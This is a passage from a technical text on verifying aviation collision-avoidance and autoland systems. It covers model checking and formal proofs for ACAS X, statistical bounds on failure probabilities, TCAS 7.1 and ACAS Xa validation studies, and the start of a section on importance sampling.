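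pₜ(s) = Σ T(s′ | s) pₜ₋₁(s′),

where the sum is over all possible next states s′.

Take an invented model of an encounter with four states. In "waiting", the controller has issued an advisory but the pilot has not reacted. In "responding", the pilot is following it. "Clear" and "NMAC", a near mid-air collision, end the encounter. Each step lasts a few seconds, with these probabilities:

| From | To waiting | To responding | To clear | To NMAC |
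|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Responding | 0 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.01 |

After one step, the failure probability is 0.1 from "waiting" and 0.01 from "responding". For two steps, the recursion gives

- from "waiting": 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.127
- from "responding": 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.0109.

With more steps the values settle at about 0.135 and 0.011. These numbers have no sampling error, and a failure probability of 10⁻¹² would take no longer to compute. By the same calculation, the risk would be about twelve times lower if pilots always reacted at once, because every encounter would then start in "responding".

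Sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to part of the model, such as the moves of a hostile or confused intruder. Engineers can then use the maximum failure probability over the intruder's possible moves instead of the average, and the recursion gives the failure probability against the worst possible intruder.

### Model checking ACAS X

*Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014), from NASA's Ames Research Center, applied this method to an early published version of ACAS X. The modelled encounters start 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The aircraft are up to 1,000 feet apart in height and climb or descend at up to 2,500 feet per minute. Each second, a pilot who has not yet reacted to an advisory has a 1/6 chance of starting to follow it, or 1/5 if the advisory is a strengthened one. Until then the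 pilot accelerates at random, as the intruder does throughout.

This model has 4.8 million states on the grid that the ACAS X designers used, and more than 500 million on the finer grids. PRISM, a standard model checker, could not analyse even a simplified version, so the researchers wrote their own program. The values at each second depend only on those one second later, so the program needs to keep just one of the 40 time steps in memory.

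Nearly all of the risk came from pilots responding slowly to advisories. The highest probability of a near mid-air collision from any starting state was 6.92 × 10⁻⁴. In encounters where the pilot follows every advisory immediately, it fell to 2.30 × 10⁻⁸, about 30,000 times lower. The remaining near mid-air collisions required the intruder to change course at unlucky moments. In the one that was traced, our aircraft is climbing steeply from below the intruder, and ACAS X does not alert because our aircraft is on course to end up well above it. The intruder then starts to climb. ACAS X advises our pilot to descend, and at that moment the intruder begins to descend as well.

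Model checking also found two kinds of odd behaviour. In one, ACAS X can leave the pilot without an advisory even though the chance of a near mid-air collision is above 10%. This can happen when both aircraft are level, less than 100 feet apart in height and within about 12 seconds of losing horizontal separation. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou attribute it to the penalties in the reward function. The behaviour is less alarming because the probability of getting into such a situation was at most 0.3% from any starting state.

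The other oddity is a split advisory, in which ACAS X alerts the pilot, withdraws the alert and then alerts again. In one example, it advised a climb for two seconds, withdrew the advice, and a second later told the pilot to descend. The designers had penalised direct reversals from climb to descend, but withdrawing an alert and issuing a new one carried a smaller penalty. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou suspect that the optimiser produced split advisories for this reason.

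These probabilities are exact for the gridded model, which only approximates the continuous equations. When an aircraft's state falls between grid points, the program spreads the probability over the surrounding points, which changes the result. To measure this effect, the researchers evaluated the same controller on different grids and then simulated the continuous equations 38.8 million times.

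| Method | Average probability of an NMAC |
|---|---|
| Model checking, 20 grid steps either side of zero for each variable | 4.85 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Model checking, 50 steps for the vertical rates and 100 for height | 2.90 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Random simulation without a grid | 2.48 to 2.58 × 10⁻⁴ (95% probability) |

The coarser grid gives almost twice the simulated value. The error is on the safe side here, but they warn that this is not guaranteed. They also found that a finer grid can reverse the ranking of two controllers on some measures, such as the number of alerts, so they recommend making the final comparison by simulation.

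Finer grids made the ACAS X controller safer only when the penalties were also changed. When researchers recomputed the table on finer grids with the same penalties, the extra precision led the new controllers to alert less often, and they had more near mid-air collisions. The researchers then searched for better penalties and found controllers on the finer grids that had about 17% fewer near mid-air collisions than the original and were at least as good on the other measures.

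### Proof over continuous states

Refining the grid shrinks the gaps between its points but never removes them. Proof avoids the grid and starts from a *hybrid system*, a model that combines continuous motion with discrete decisions. The controller chooses an advisory, the pilot chooses an acceleration, the aircraft move according to differential equations for a while, and then the controller chooses again.

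There are infinitely many possible flights, so the proof cannot check them one by one. It relies on an *invariant*, a set of states that includes every starting state, includes no failure state, and cannot be left through either a decision or the motion. Every flight therefore stays inside the set and never fails.

A *barrier certificate* is a function B that describes such a set. It is zero or less in every starting state, greater than zero in every failure state, and never increases along the motion. For example, suppose our aircraft is descending at v feet per second towards a height that it must not go below, d feet beneath it. The pilot slows the descent by at least a feet per second every second until the aircraft is level. We can use

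B = v²/(2a) − d,

the height needed to level off minus the height available. If the pilot actually slows at some rate b, which is at least a, then v falls at rate b and d falls at rate v. B therefore changes at the rate v(1 − b/a), which is zero or negative. If B starts at zero or below, it stays there, and d can never become negative, because B would then be positive.

An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute needs 37.5 feet to level off if the pilot responds to a climb advisory with the minimum acceleration in VCAS, 8.33 feet per second squared. The proof covers every speed, every height and every way the pilot might vary the acceleration above that minimum, but it doesn't cover a pilot who pulls up more gently.

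Checking a proposed certificate is usually much easier than finding one. A theorem prover may fail to find a proof because the system is unsafe or because the search missed a valid argument. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out that both model checking and hybrid-system proof have difficulty with large, complex state spaces. People who use these methods therefore tend to simplify the model or analyse only part of the system.

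### Proving which ACAS X advisories are safe

The ACAS X table divides its state space into about 29 million interpolation regions, far too many to write into a hybrid-system proof. For each type of advisory, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) instead worked out a region of states in which following that advisory prevents every near mid-air collision. Their FAA-sponsored paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, proves this with the theorem prover KeYmaera X and only then compares the regions with the table.

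For a climb advisory, they looked at the lowest path the pilot may take, which is to accelerate upwards at the minimum rate a until the aircraft reaches the required vertical speed w, and then hold that speed. Every permitted path lies on or above this one. An intruder therefore cannot cause a near mid-air collision if it is more than 100 feet below the lowest path whenever the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally. If our aircraft starts level and the pilot reacts at once, the lowest path has climbed

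wt − w²/(2a)

feet after t seconds, once the aircraft has reached speed w. For an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, w is 25 feet per second and a is a quarter of g, so the path has climbed 25t − 39 feet. This passes 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. A level intruder at our height is therefore in the safe region if the aircraft will stay more than 500 feet apart horizontally for at least that long.

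A condition that must hold at every future moment is convenient for a proof but slow to test on billions of states. They therefore also described each region with formulas that a computer can evaluate directly, and proved that the two descriptions are equivalent.

The proofs depend on these assumptions:

- Seen from above, the aircraft fly in straight lines at constant speed.
- The intruder's vertical speed never changes.
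- The pilot starts to comply within a stated delay, and then accelerates at no less than a quarter of g, or a third of g for a strengthened advisory.
- Before complying, the pilot may accelerate up or down, within a stated limit.
- There is only one intruder.

Some of these assumptions are harsh and others are lenient. With a delay of five seconds and an acceleration limit of half of g, the proof has to allow for a pilot who hears "climb" and dives as hard as the limit permits. Starting from level flight, the aircraft would be 200 feet lower after five seconds and descending at 4,800 feet per minute. Jeannin and colleagues accept that this may be unrealistic. Keeping the intruder's vertical speed constant is lenient, because real aircraft level off and change course. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, criticise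 earlier analyses for such severe restrictions and model the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions.

Jeannin and colleagues then compared their regions with version 13 of the ACAS X table, which has seven variables and 648 billion grid points. The comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores, with each core checking about 2,000 states a second. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed their condition and another advisory would have met it.

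About 15 billion of the 196 billion states in which ACAS X had not yet issued an alert were counterexamples. Most of these didn't worry the designers, because when the aircraft are still far apart, ACAS X deliberately starts with a mild advisory such as "do not climb" and strengthens it later if necessary. So Jeannin and colleagues proved regions for a weaker condition, which they call *safeable*. An advisory is safeable if it is already safe or can still be made safe by a later one. Under this condition, between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on the assumed delay and accelerations. In another 11 to 14 billion states, no advisory met the condition. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary for safety, so a state that fails them isn't always dangerous.

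In some of the counterexamples, ACAS X gave plainly bad advice. In one, our aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. The intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet above, descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and the two will pass each other in 20 seconds. If neither pilot does anything, we climb 660 feet while the intruder descends 500, and we pass 560 feet above it. ACAS X issues "do not climb". If our pilot obeys immediately, our aircraft levels off after climbing another 68 feet, the intruder descends to 100 feet above our starting height, and the two pass 32 feet apart. A later advisory might still prevent a collision, but the first one creates the danger. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulations and was already correcting it.

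In one safeable counterexample, the intruder is 300 feet above us and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while we are descending at 2,000. The table advises maintaining the descent. Even if we followed the strongest descent advisory, 2,500 feet per minute, the intruder would still be descending faster and would catch up with us. Telling our pilot to climb would resolve the encounter.

The regions cover continuous states, but the comparison with the table covers only the table's grid points. ACAS X interpolates between those points in flight, so Jeannin and colleagues describe the comparison as a thorough test rather than a verification. They also assumed that ACAS X knows both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly.

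### What proof can replace in certification

Both studies examined the logic of ACAS X, not the program that runs it on board. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, sets out how the objectives for that program change when a manufacturer uses formal methods. A proof can replace some reviews and tests if the manufacturer justifies the method and its assumptions. Tests on the flight computer are still necessary because a proof about the source code doesn't cover the hardware.

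Airbus uses tools based on *abstract interpretation*, which works through a program with ranges in place of exact values, much like the check of whole grid cells. If a program divides by v + 1 and v is always between 0 and 200, the divisor is between 1 and 201, so it is never zero. In 2003, one such tool, Astrée, proved that the primary flight-control program of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of code, contains no run-time errors such as a division by zero or a number too large for its storage. No test could have shown this for all inputs. But a program without such errors can still move the rudder the wrong way.

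Cofer and Miller, in *DO 333 case studies*, applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to the same flight guidance system to show what evidence each can contribute under DO-178C. They did not attempt a complete certification. A bug in one of these tools could lead it to approve faulty code, so the manufacturer may have to *qualify* the tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough for the job. Formal-methods tools had rarely been qualified, according to NASA's *DO 330 case studies KT*, so NASA paid for trial qualifications of two of them between 2014 and 2016.

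### Code, specification and model

People often describe a system as "formally verified" without adding what somebody proved about it. Three claims are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence:

- *The code meets its specification.* Tests, reviews and the methods in DO-333 support this.
- *The specification is safe.* Jeannin and colleagues addressed this for ACAS X by proving which advisories prevent a collision in their model.
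- *The model matches the aircraft.* Only measurements of real aircraft, pilots and sensors can support this.

The "do not climb" example shows that a program can meet its specification and still be unsafe. If the specification is to issue the advisory in the table, then a program that issues "do not climb" in that state meets it, and a proof that the code meets it would succeed. The fault is in the specification, because in the model that advisory brings the aircraft within 32 feet of each other.

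That verdict depends in turn on the model's assumption that the intruder keeps descending at 1,500 feet per minute for the full 20 seconds. Jeannin and colleagues mention that real aircraft may be more likely to level off than to continue at a high vertical rate. Suppose the intruder starts to level off immediately, at a quarter of g, and ends up about 560 feet above our starting height. If we continue to climb, we reach its height just as the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally, which is a near mid-air collision. If our pilot obeys "do not climb", the aircraft pass almost 500 feet apart. The same advisory therefore causes a collision if the intruder keeps descending and prevents one if it levels off. No proof can establish how often pilots do each, so engineers have to get that from recorded flights.

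## Estimating a failure probability from random simulation runs

Once engineers have an encounter model, they can use *Monte Carlo simulation* to estimate how often a system fails: they simulate encounters drawn from the model and count the failures. Computer scientists call this *statistical model checking* when a program checks every run against a precise specification. *Automatic Verification of LLVM Code* (2020) explains that statistical model checking can be used to estimate a probability or to test whether it exceeds a given threshold. A regulator who has set a failure target mainly needs the threshold test.

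### How many runs without a failure

Suppose each run fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers choose n so that this chance equals some small number α, usually 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

If a system fails each run with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p for small p, since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. If 3 million runs all succeed, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁶, because a system with a higher failure probability would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in every run.

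| Claimed failure probability | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence | Time for 95%, one core, one second per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 8 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 35 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 95 years |

A thousand cores would bring the 95 years down to about 35 days.

The 95% describes the reliability of the procedure, not the probability that this particular system meets the target, which also depends on what we believed beforehand. The two are equal under Littlewood and Strigini's flat prior, which gives a probability of e⁻³, or about 5%, that the failure rate exceeds 3/t₀ after t₀ hours without a failure.

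### When some runs fail

A test that allows no failures can reject a system that meets its target. If the target is a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, a system with a true probability of 10⁻⁷, ten times better, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million runs. The tester can reduce this risk by planning more runs and allowing a few failures.

The exact calculation is due to Clopper and Pearson. If k of n runs fail, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is exactly 5%:

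Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i runs fail. With k = 0 this is the zero-failure rule again.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed to claim 10⁻⁶ | Chance that a system with 10⁻⁷ passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 97% |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 99% |

For an interval with both a lower and an upper limit, the tester splits the 5% between the two ends. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) notes that this method reaches at least the stated confidence for every value of p. The more familiar formula, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, can fall short of that confidence. For example, after a million runs without a failure, it gives an interval containing only zero.

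The precision of an estimate depends mostly on how many failures the tester has seen. With k failures, the 95% interval extends about 2/√k of the estimate to either side, so a hundred failures give the probability to within about 20%. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou's 38.8 million simulations of ACAS X contained nearly 10,000 near mid-air collisions (NMACs), so their interval extended only 2% to either side.

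*Hoeffding's bound* is simpler but can cost far more runs. The chance that the observed share of failures differs from p by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²), so

n = ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

runs are enough to get within ε. For an estimate within 0.005 at 95% confidence, this gives about 74,000 runs. In *Automatic Verification of LLVM Code*, a tool called Lodin reached that precision after 31,883 runs with Clopper and Pearson's method, for a probability near 0.29. The gap is much wider for rare failures. To show by Hoeffding's bound that p is below 10⁻⁶, a tester needs 1.5 trillion clean runs, or 500,000 times as many as by the exact method. The bound has to hold even for p = ½, where results vary most, and makes no use of the fact that results hardly vary when nearly every run succeeds. It remains useful for planning when p is not small, because the tester can calculate n before the first run. *Formal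 Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) uses it this way.

### Deciding during the test

A tester can also check the results as they come in, provided the rule for stopping is fixed in advance. The classic rule is Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*. Suppose a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ is unacceptable and 10⁻⁷ is good. After n million runs with k failures, the results are

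10ᵏ × e^(−0.9n)

times as likely for the unacceptable system as for the good one. The tester accepts the system when this ratio falls to 1/19 and rejects it when the ratio reaches 19, which keeps the chance of either mistake at about 5%. With no failures, the test ends in acceptance after 3.3 million runs. Each failure adds about 2.6 million runs to that, and a second failure within the first 1.8 million means rejection. The test promises nothing for systems between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, a range known as the *indifference region*.

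Sequential methods also save runs when estimating p. In *Efficient Parallel Statistical Model Checking of Biochemical Networks* (2009), one sequential method needed 1,124 runs to estimate a probability in a model of the cell cycle, while a plan that assumed the worst case needed 2,648. Both intervals contained the exact value, 0.105, calculated with PRISM.

### The number of variables doesn't matter, but the distribution does

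None of these formulas contains the number of state variables, because each run gives a single result, success or failure. Estimating the failure probability is like estimating the bias of a coin by tossing it. Four extra variables increased the number of states in VCAS from 36.5 million to 93 trillion, but in either case 3 million runs without a failure support a claim that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁶. The extra variables only make each run a little slower.

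The price is that the result is an average. If D(s) is the probability that the simulator draws encounter s, and f(s) is 1 when the system fails in it and 0 otherwise, then the runs estimate

p = Σ D(s) f(s).

Three million runs leave nearly all of the 93 trillion states unvisited, and the system can be wrong in any number of them and still have a low failure probability, as long as they are rare under D. If a system fails in 1% of one type of encounter, and that type makes up 1 in 10,000 simulated encounters, those failures add 10⁻⁶ to its failure probability under D. If real aircraft meet this type ten times as often, the failures add 10⁻⁵ in practice, and more runs drawn from D would not reveal the difference.

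Engineers can allow for some error in D. If no encounter is more than c times as frequent in reality as in the simulator, the true failure probability is at most c times the simulated one. But no finite c works if the simulator never generates some encounters that occur in reality. If the system always fails in such encounters, and they make up one in a million real encounters, the true failure probability is at least 10⁻⁶ even if 3 billion simulated runs produce no failures.

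### From encounters to flight hours

*Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) gives the figures needed to turn a probability per encounter into a rate per flight hour for American airspace:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Encounters per flight hour | 0.0163, or one every 61 hours |
| Probability of an NMAC per encounter, without TCAS | 0.0031 |
| NMACs per flight hour, without TCAS | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
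| Share of that risk remaining with TCAS 7.1 on both aircraft | 1.59% |
| NMACs per flight hour, with TCAS 7.1 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

The remaining share is the *risk ratio*, the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. The last line is equivalent to about one NMAC per 1.2 million flight hours, if both pilots respond. Most NMACs do not end in a collision, so this rate is not directly comparable with 10⁻⁹.

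Both the encounter rate and the failure probability per encounter are uncertain. Espindle and colleagues counted seven times as many encounters per hour in the United States as an earlier study had found in Europe, a difference that would change the final failure rate by the same factor. If engineers have a 95% upper bound for the encounter rate and another for the failure probability per encounter, the product is an upper bound on the final rate with at least 90% confidence.

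The number of runs needed also depends on what counts as an encounter. If one dangerous encounter occurs every 100,000 flight hours, as in the earlier example, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires 30,000 clean runs. If 0.0163 encounters occur every hour, most of them harmless, the system can fail in at most one of 16 million encounters to meet the same target, and the tester needs 49 million clean runs.

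### Did TCAS 7.1 improve on 7.0?

The FAA sponsored the 2009 study to decide whether airlines should upgrade their TCAS software. Version 7.1 was meant to reverse an advisory in time when the other aircraft thwarts it, as happened at Überlingen. It also replaced the spoken instruction "adjust vertical speed" with "level off", because some pilots had adjusted in the wrong direction. Espindle and colleagues simulated 500,000 encounters with each version. The last column gives Lincoln Laboratory's earlier risk ratios for version 7.0, calculated using a European encounter model.

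| Other aircraft | Version 7.0 | Version 7.1 | Version 7.0, European encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has TCAS, pilot responds | 1.61% | 1.59% | 2.0% |
| Has TCAS, pilot ignores it | 9.85% | 9.61% | 23.1% |
| Has no TCAS | 12.46% | 12.29% | 23.1% |

The study's tables of risk ratios have no confidence intervals, so readers have to work out whether a difference as small as 1.61% against 1.59% could be due to chance. Suppose first that each version had met its own 500,000 encounters, drawn directly from the encounter model. We would expect about 25.0 NMACs with version 7.0 and 24.6 with version 7.1. The standard error of the difference between the counts is about 7, so a difference of less than one NMAC could easily be due to chance. Detecting such a small difference with this method would take nearly 600 million encounters for each version.

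But both versions flew the same encounters. In most of them, both succeed or both fail, and these encounters don't show which version is better. *McNemar's test* therefore uses only the encounters in which one version succeeds and the other fails. If the versions were equally good, each would succeed in about half of these. The probability that five such encounters all favour a given version is then 1/32, or about 3%.

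Espindle and colleagues report that, when both pilots respond, version 7.1 prevents 11.8 × 10⁻⁹ of version 7.0's NMACs per flight hour and causes 0.67 × 10⁻⁹ new ones. At 0.0163 encounters an hour, the two versions give different results in about one encounter in 1.3 million, so observing five differences would take about 6.5 million encounters. Pairing reduces the simulation needed for the test by a factor of roughly ninety, but 500,000 directly drawn encounters would still probably contain no differences.

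The study avoided this problem by using importance sampling, which draws dangerous encounters more often and then gives them less weight in the result. About 45% of its encounters would have been NMACs without TCAS, compared with 0.3% in the model, so it drew them about 150 times as often as they occur in the model. If this also holds for the encounters in which the versions differ, the study contained about 54 that favoured version 7.1 and 3 that favoured 7.0, which is far too lopsided to be chance. Even at a third of that oversampling, the split would be 18 to 1, and the probability of a split at least that favourable to 7.1 would be about 1 in 26,000 if neither version were better. The improvement is therefore probably more than sampling error. A proper test would use the weighted difference for each encounter, since a few heavily weighted encounters could account for most of the result.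 Espindle and colleagues did not publish these differences.

One of the published rates is probably wrong. The difference between the two rates should equal the fall in the total NMAC rate. It does when both pilots respond to TCAS, but when the other pilot ignores it, the table gives 187 × 10⁻⁹ and 6.3 × 10⁻⁹, while the total fell by only about 140 × 10⁻⁹. The study's text gives the ratio between the two rates as 3.7, which fits the totals, so the 6.3 should probably be about 50.

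Even if the improvement is real, it prevents one NMAC in about 90 million flight hours when both pilots respond. The choice of encounter model has a much larger effect (see the last column of the table). Espindle and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the models' results to how often aircraft fly level, which is 60% to 75% in the American model and 35% to 55% in the European one. TCAS has more trouble tracking an aircraft that is climbing or descending. The better argument for the upgrade is that the improvement is more than ten times larger when a pilot ignores TCAS.

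### The European validation of ACAS Xa

The *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, describes a much larger comparison, between ACAS Xa and TCAS 7.1. EUROCONTROL had built a new encounter model from 12 million flight hours of radar data and used it to generate 9 million encounters, which it says represent about thirty billion flight hours. Running them with different systems and sensors on board took about 140 million simulations and three months of cloud computing.

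Without any collision avoidance, the encounters contained 3,835 NMACs after weighting. The risk ratio was about 4.9% with TCAS. With ACAS Xa, it was 3.7% when the other aircraft broadcast its position and 4.2% when it didn't, reductions in risk of about 24% and 16% relative to TCAS. EUROCONTROL has more than 99% confidence that ACAS Xa is safer overall.

Pairing helped here too. If we treat the weighted NMACs as plain counts, about 188 remained with TCAS and 161 with ACAS Xa in the less favourable case. Two separate samples with those counts would give only about 93% confidence that ACAS Xa is better.

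EUROCONTROL looked mainly for situations in which ACAS Xa was less safe than TCAS, and found one. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, when both aircraft have a collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xa was worse, with more than 99% confidence. EUROCONTROL used 6.6 million of its 9 million encounters on this combination. In some encounters where both aircraft climb or descend together, ACAS Xa's instruction to level off took one aircraft through the other's height. EUROCONTROL judged the weakness acceptable because the risk ratio between equipped aircraft was below 0.2% for both systems, and because ACAS Xa cut the risk by up to 47% when one pilot ignored the advisory.

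Chasing every small difference would soon become impractical. EUROCONTROL calculated that comparing the two systems above 30,000 feet, with both aircraft equipped, would take about 420 million encounters. For ordinary planning it uses the fact that the difference, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the number of encounters. If 50,000 encounters give a difference of 1.2 standard errors, and 99% confidence requires 2.326, the total must be

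50,000 × (2.326 / 1.2)² ≈ 188,000.

The study settled on about 2,000 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in the simulated traffic, which it considers enough to estimate a risk ratio to within about 0.1 percentage points. It argues that smaller differences cannot reasonably be distinguished, because a single unusual encounter missing from the model could outweigh them. By that standard, the difference of 0.02 points between TCAS 7.0 and 7.1 is too small to matter, regardless of the result of the significance test.

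The thirty billion simulated flight hours include only the kinds of encounter recorded in the radar data, so they would not reveal failures in other kinds. The zero-failure rule also applies to the radar data. If a kind of encounter never appeared in 12 million flight hours, we can say with 95% confidence only that it happens less than once in 4 million hours. If ACAS Xa always failed in such an encounter, the result could be 250 NMACs in a billion hours. EUROCONTROL recommends monitoring the system in service for this reason.

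The simulated pilots also behave better than real ones. In the main comparison, they all respond after five seconds. EUROCONTROL estimates from real operations that TCAS has reduced collisions over Europe from one every three years to one every ten. This reduction of about 70% is well below the 95% that a risk ratio of 4.9% would mean. EASA's *Opinion No 03/2024* (2024) proposed rules that would let aircraft carry either system.

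### Automatic landing

Aviation authorities have combined simulation with test flights for automatic landing since at least the FAA's *AC-20-57* (1968). A failure here is a touchdown in the wrong place or at the wrong angle or speed. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* requires manufacturers to show that the aircraft is unlikely enough to be classed as "improbable" to touch down less than 60 metres past the start of the runway or beyond the end of the touchdown-zone lights, which is at 823 metres according to EASA's *CS-AWO Issue 2*. It also sets limits on distance from the centreline, sink rate and bank angle.

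Manufacturers have to meet these limits in two situations:

- All variables, such as wind and aircraft weight, follow their expected distribution. The traditional target for most of the limits is one exceedance in a million landings.
- One variable is at its most critical value while the others vary as expected. Here the traditional target is one in 100,000.

The critical-value condition is needed because a system can meet the average target and still fail too often in rare conditions. Suppose a strong crosswind occurs in 1% of landings, and the system misses the runway zone in one of 20,000 of those. This adds 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the average, which is within the target, but with the crosswind fixed at its worst the failure probability is 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the limit. By the zero-failure rule, the manufacturer needs 3 million simulated landings without a failure for the average, and another 300,000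 for each variable held at its critical value.

Test flights could never supply those numbers, because a hundred landings without a failure show only that the failure probability is below about 3%. Test flights are used instead to show that the simulator is accurate, and EASA accepts either statistical or deterministic methods for this.

Even good agreement between the simulator and test flights leaves large uncertainty about rare events. Suppose the simulated touchdown points follow a normal curve centred 440 metres down the runway with a standard deviation of 80 metres. Both limits are then nearly five standard deviations away, and the aircraft lands beyond each about once in a million landings. A hundred test landings determine the standard deviation only to within about 14%. If it is really 91 metres, the flights could still seem to agree with the simulator, but the aircraft would land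 short about 15 times in a million. Real touchdown points may also depart from a normal curve that far from the centre.

The simulations of touchdown accuracy assume that the equipment works. For landings in very poor visibility, some systems have to keep working after a single failure. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* requires the total loss of such a system close to the ground to be extremely remote. Manufacturers show this mainly by analysis, supported where necessary by simulation and flight tests. Airlines then check their own landings. The Civil Aviation Authority of Kosovo's form for this, *Operational demonstration form Auto Approach and Auto Land Performance* (2016), counts a landing as successful only if the aircraft touches down between 60 and 900 metres from the threshold and meets several other conditions.

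### Mistakes that make the evidence look stronger

*Stopping when the result looks good* makes a system more likely to pass when it shouldn't, and it is tempting because simulations are easy to extend. Suppose a tester plans 3 million clean runs to show a failure probability below 10⁻⁶, sees one failure and extends the test to 4.7 million runs, which would have been the right number if the test had been planned to allow one failure. After a second failure, the tester extends it to 6.3 million. Under this procedure, a system that fails with probability exactly 10⁻⁶ has a 9.4% chance of passing instead of 5%. If the tester keeps extending the test after every failure, the system is certain to pass eventually.

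EUROCONTROL ran its safety simulations until the results were significant or the computing resources ran out, so its stated confidence levels are somewhat too high. Results reported at more than 99% could still be above 95% after correcting for this, but a result that only just reaches 95% would fall below it. The number of comparisons is another reason to doubt such a borderline result, since about one in twenty would reach 95% by chance if the two systems were identical.

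Reusing runs after a redesign can hide failures. Suppose 3 million runs produce five failures, and the designers add a rule for each of those five encounters. The same 3 million runs now all succeed, which seems to support a claim that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁶. But if the new rules don't help in any other encounter, the system still fails about five times in 3 million new encounters. The designers have to test the new version on encounters they didn't use in the redesign.

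Engineers can keep the result of an old simulated encounter if they check that the new version issues the same advisories throughout it, since the outcome is then the same. This saves computing time but provides no new test cases. Designs change often. SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European air traffic research partnership, needed 17 sets of fast simulations to follow successive versions of the collision avoidance system ACAS Xa. According to minutes from RTCA (2023), its committee was already considering further changes by November 2022.

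*Counting dependent runs as independent* inflates n. Suppose engineers generate 30,000 encounters and simulate each a hundred times with different sensor noise. They have 3 million runs, but if the geometry of an encounter largely decides its outcome, the hundred repetitions add little. When m runs share an encounter and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of runs is roughly

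n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With a correlation ρ of 0.5, the 3 million runs give about as much information as 59,000 independent runs. If none of them fails, they support a claim that the failure probability is below 5 × 10⁻⁵, instead of 10⁻⁶. Nobody can measure ρ from runs that never fail, so the cautious choice is to count only the 30,000 encounters and claim 10⁻⁴.

Espindle and colleagues simulated 500,000 encounters between two aircraft with and without a small change to the TCAS software, to check that the change made no difference. They did this for seven combinations of equipment and pilot response, and no outcome differed. That makes 3.5 million comparisons, but they all use the same 500,000 encounters, so the sample size for the zero-failure rule is 500,000. A mistake in the software that manages the runs can reduce the effective sample size even more. If a thousand computers start their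 random-number generators from the same seed, they all simulate the same encounters, and the effective number of runs is a thousandth of the total.

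## Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

Showing by direct sampling that a failure probability is below 10⁻⁹ takes about 3 billion runs without a failure, and almost none of those runs come close to one. Engineers can avoid most of this work by making the simulator produce dangerous situations more often. How they do this depends on their goal. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) distinguishes estimating the failure probability from *falsification*, which is the search for any failure, and from the search for the most likely failure. Engineers have to correct an estimate for the extra dangerous situations, but a search needs no correction because designers can learn from a failure however it came about.

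### Importance sampling

Espindle and colleagues used *importance sampling* in their study of TCAS 7.1. In place of the simulator's usual distribution D, engineers draw encounters from another distribution B, in which failures are common, and give encounter s the weight

w(s) = D(s) / B(s).

The estimate is the average of w(s) × f(s) over all n runs, where f(s) is again 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If B produces some encounter 150 times as often as D does, each appearance gets a weight of 1/150, so on average the encounter contributes as much to the estimate as it would if the runs were sampled from D. B can be any distribution that can produce every failure possible under D.

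Suppose a system fails whenever a gust of wind is more than five standard deviations above average, and gusts follow a normal curve. The failure probability p is then about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. *Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2018) shows that direct sampling needs about 100/p runs, here 350 million, for a standard error of 10% of the estimate.

Now draw the gusts from a normal curve centred at 5. About half of them cause a failure, and a gust of size x has the weight

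w(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x−5)²/2) = e^(12.5 − 5x).

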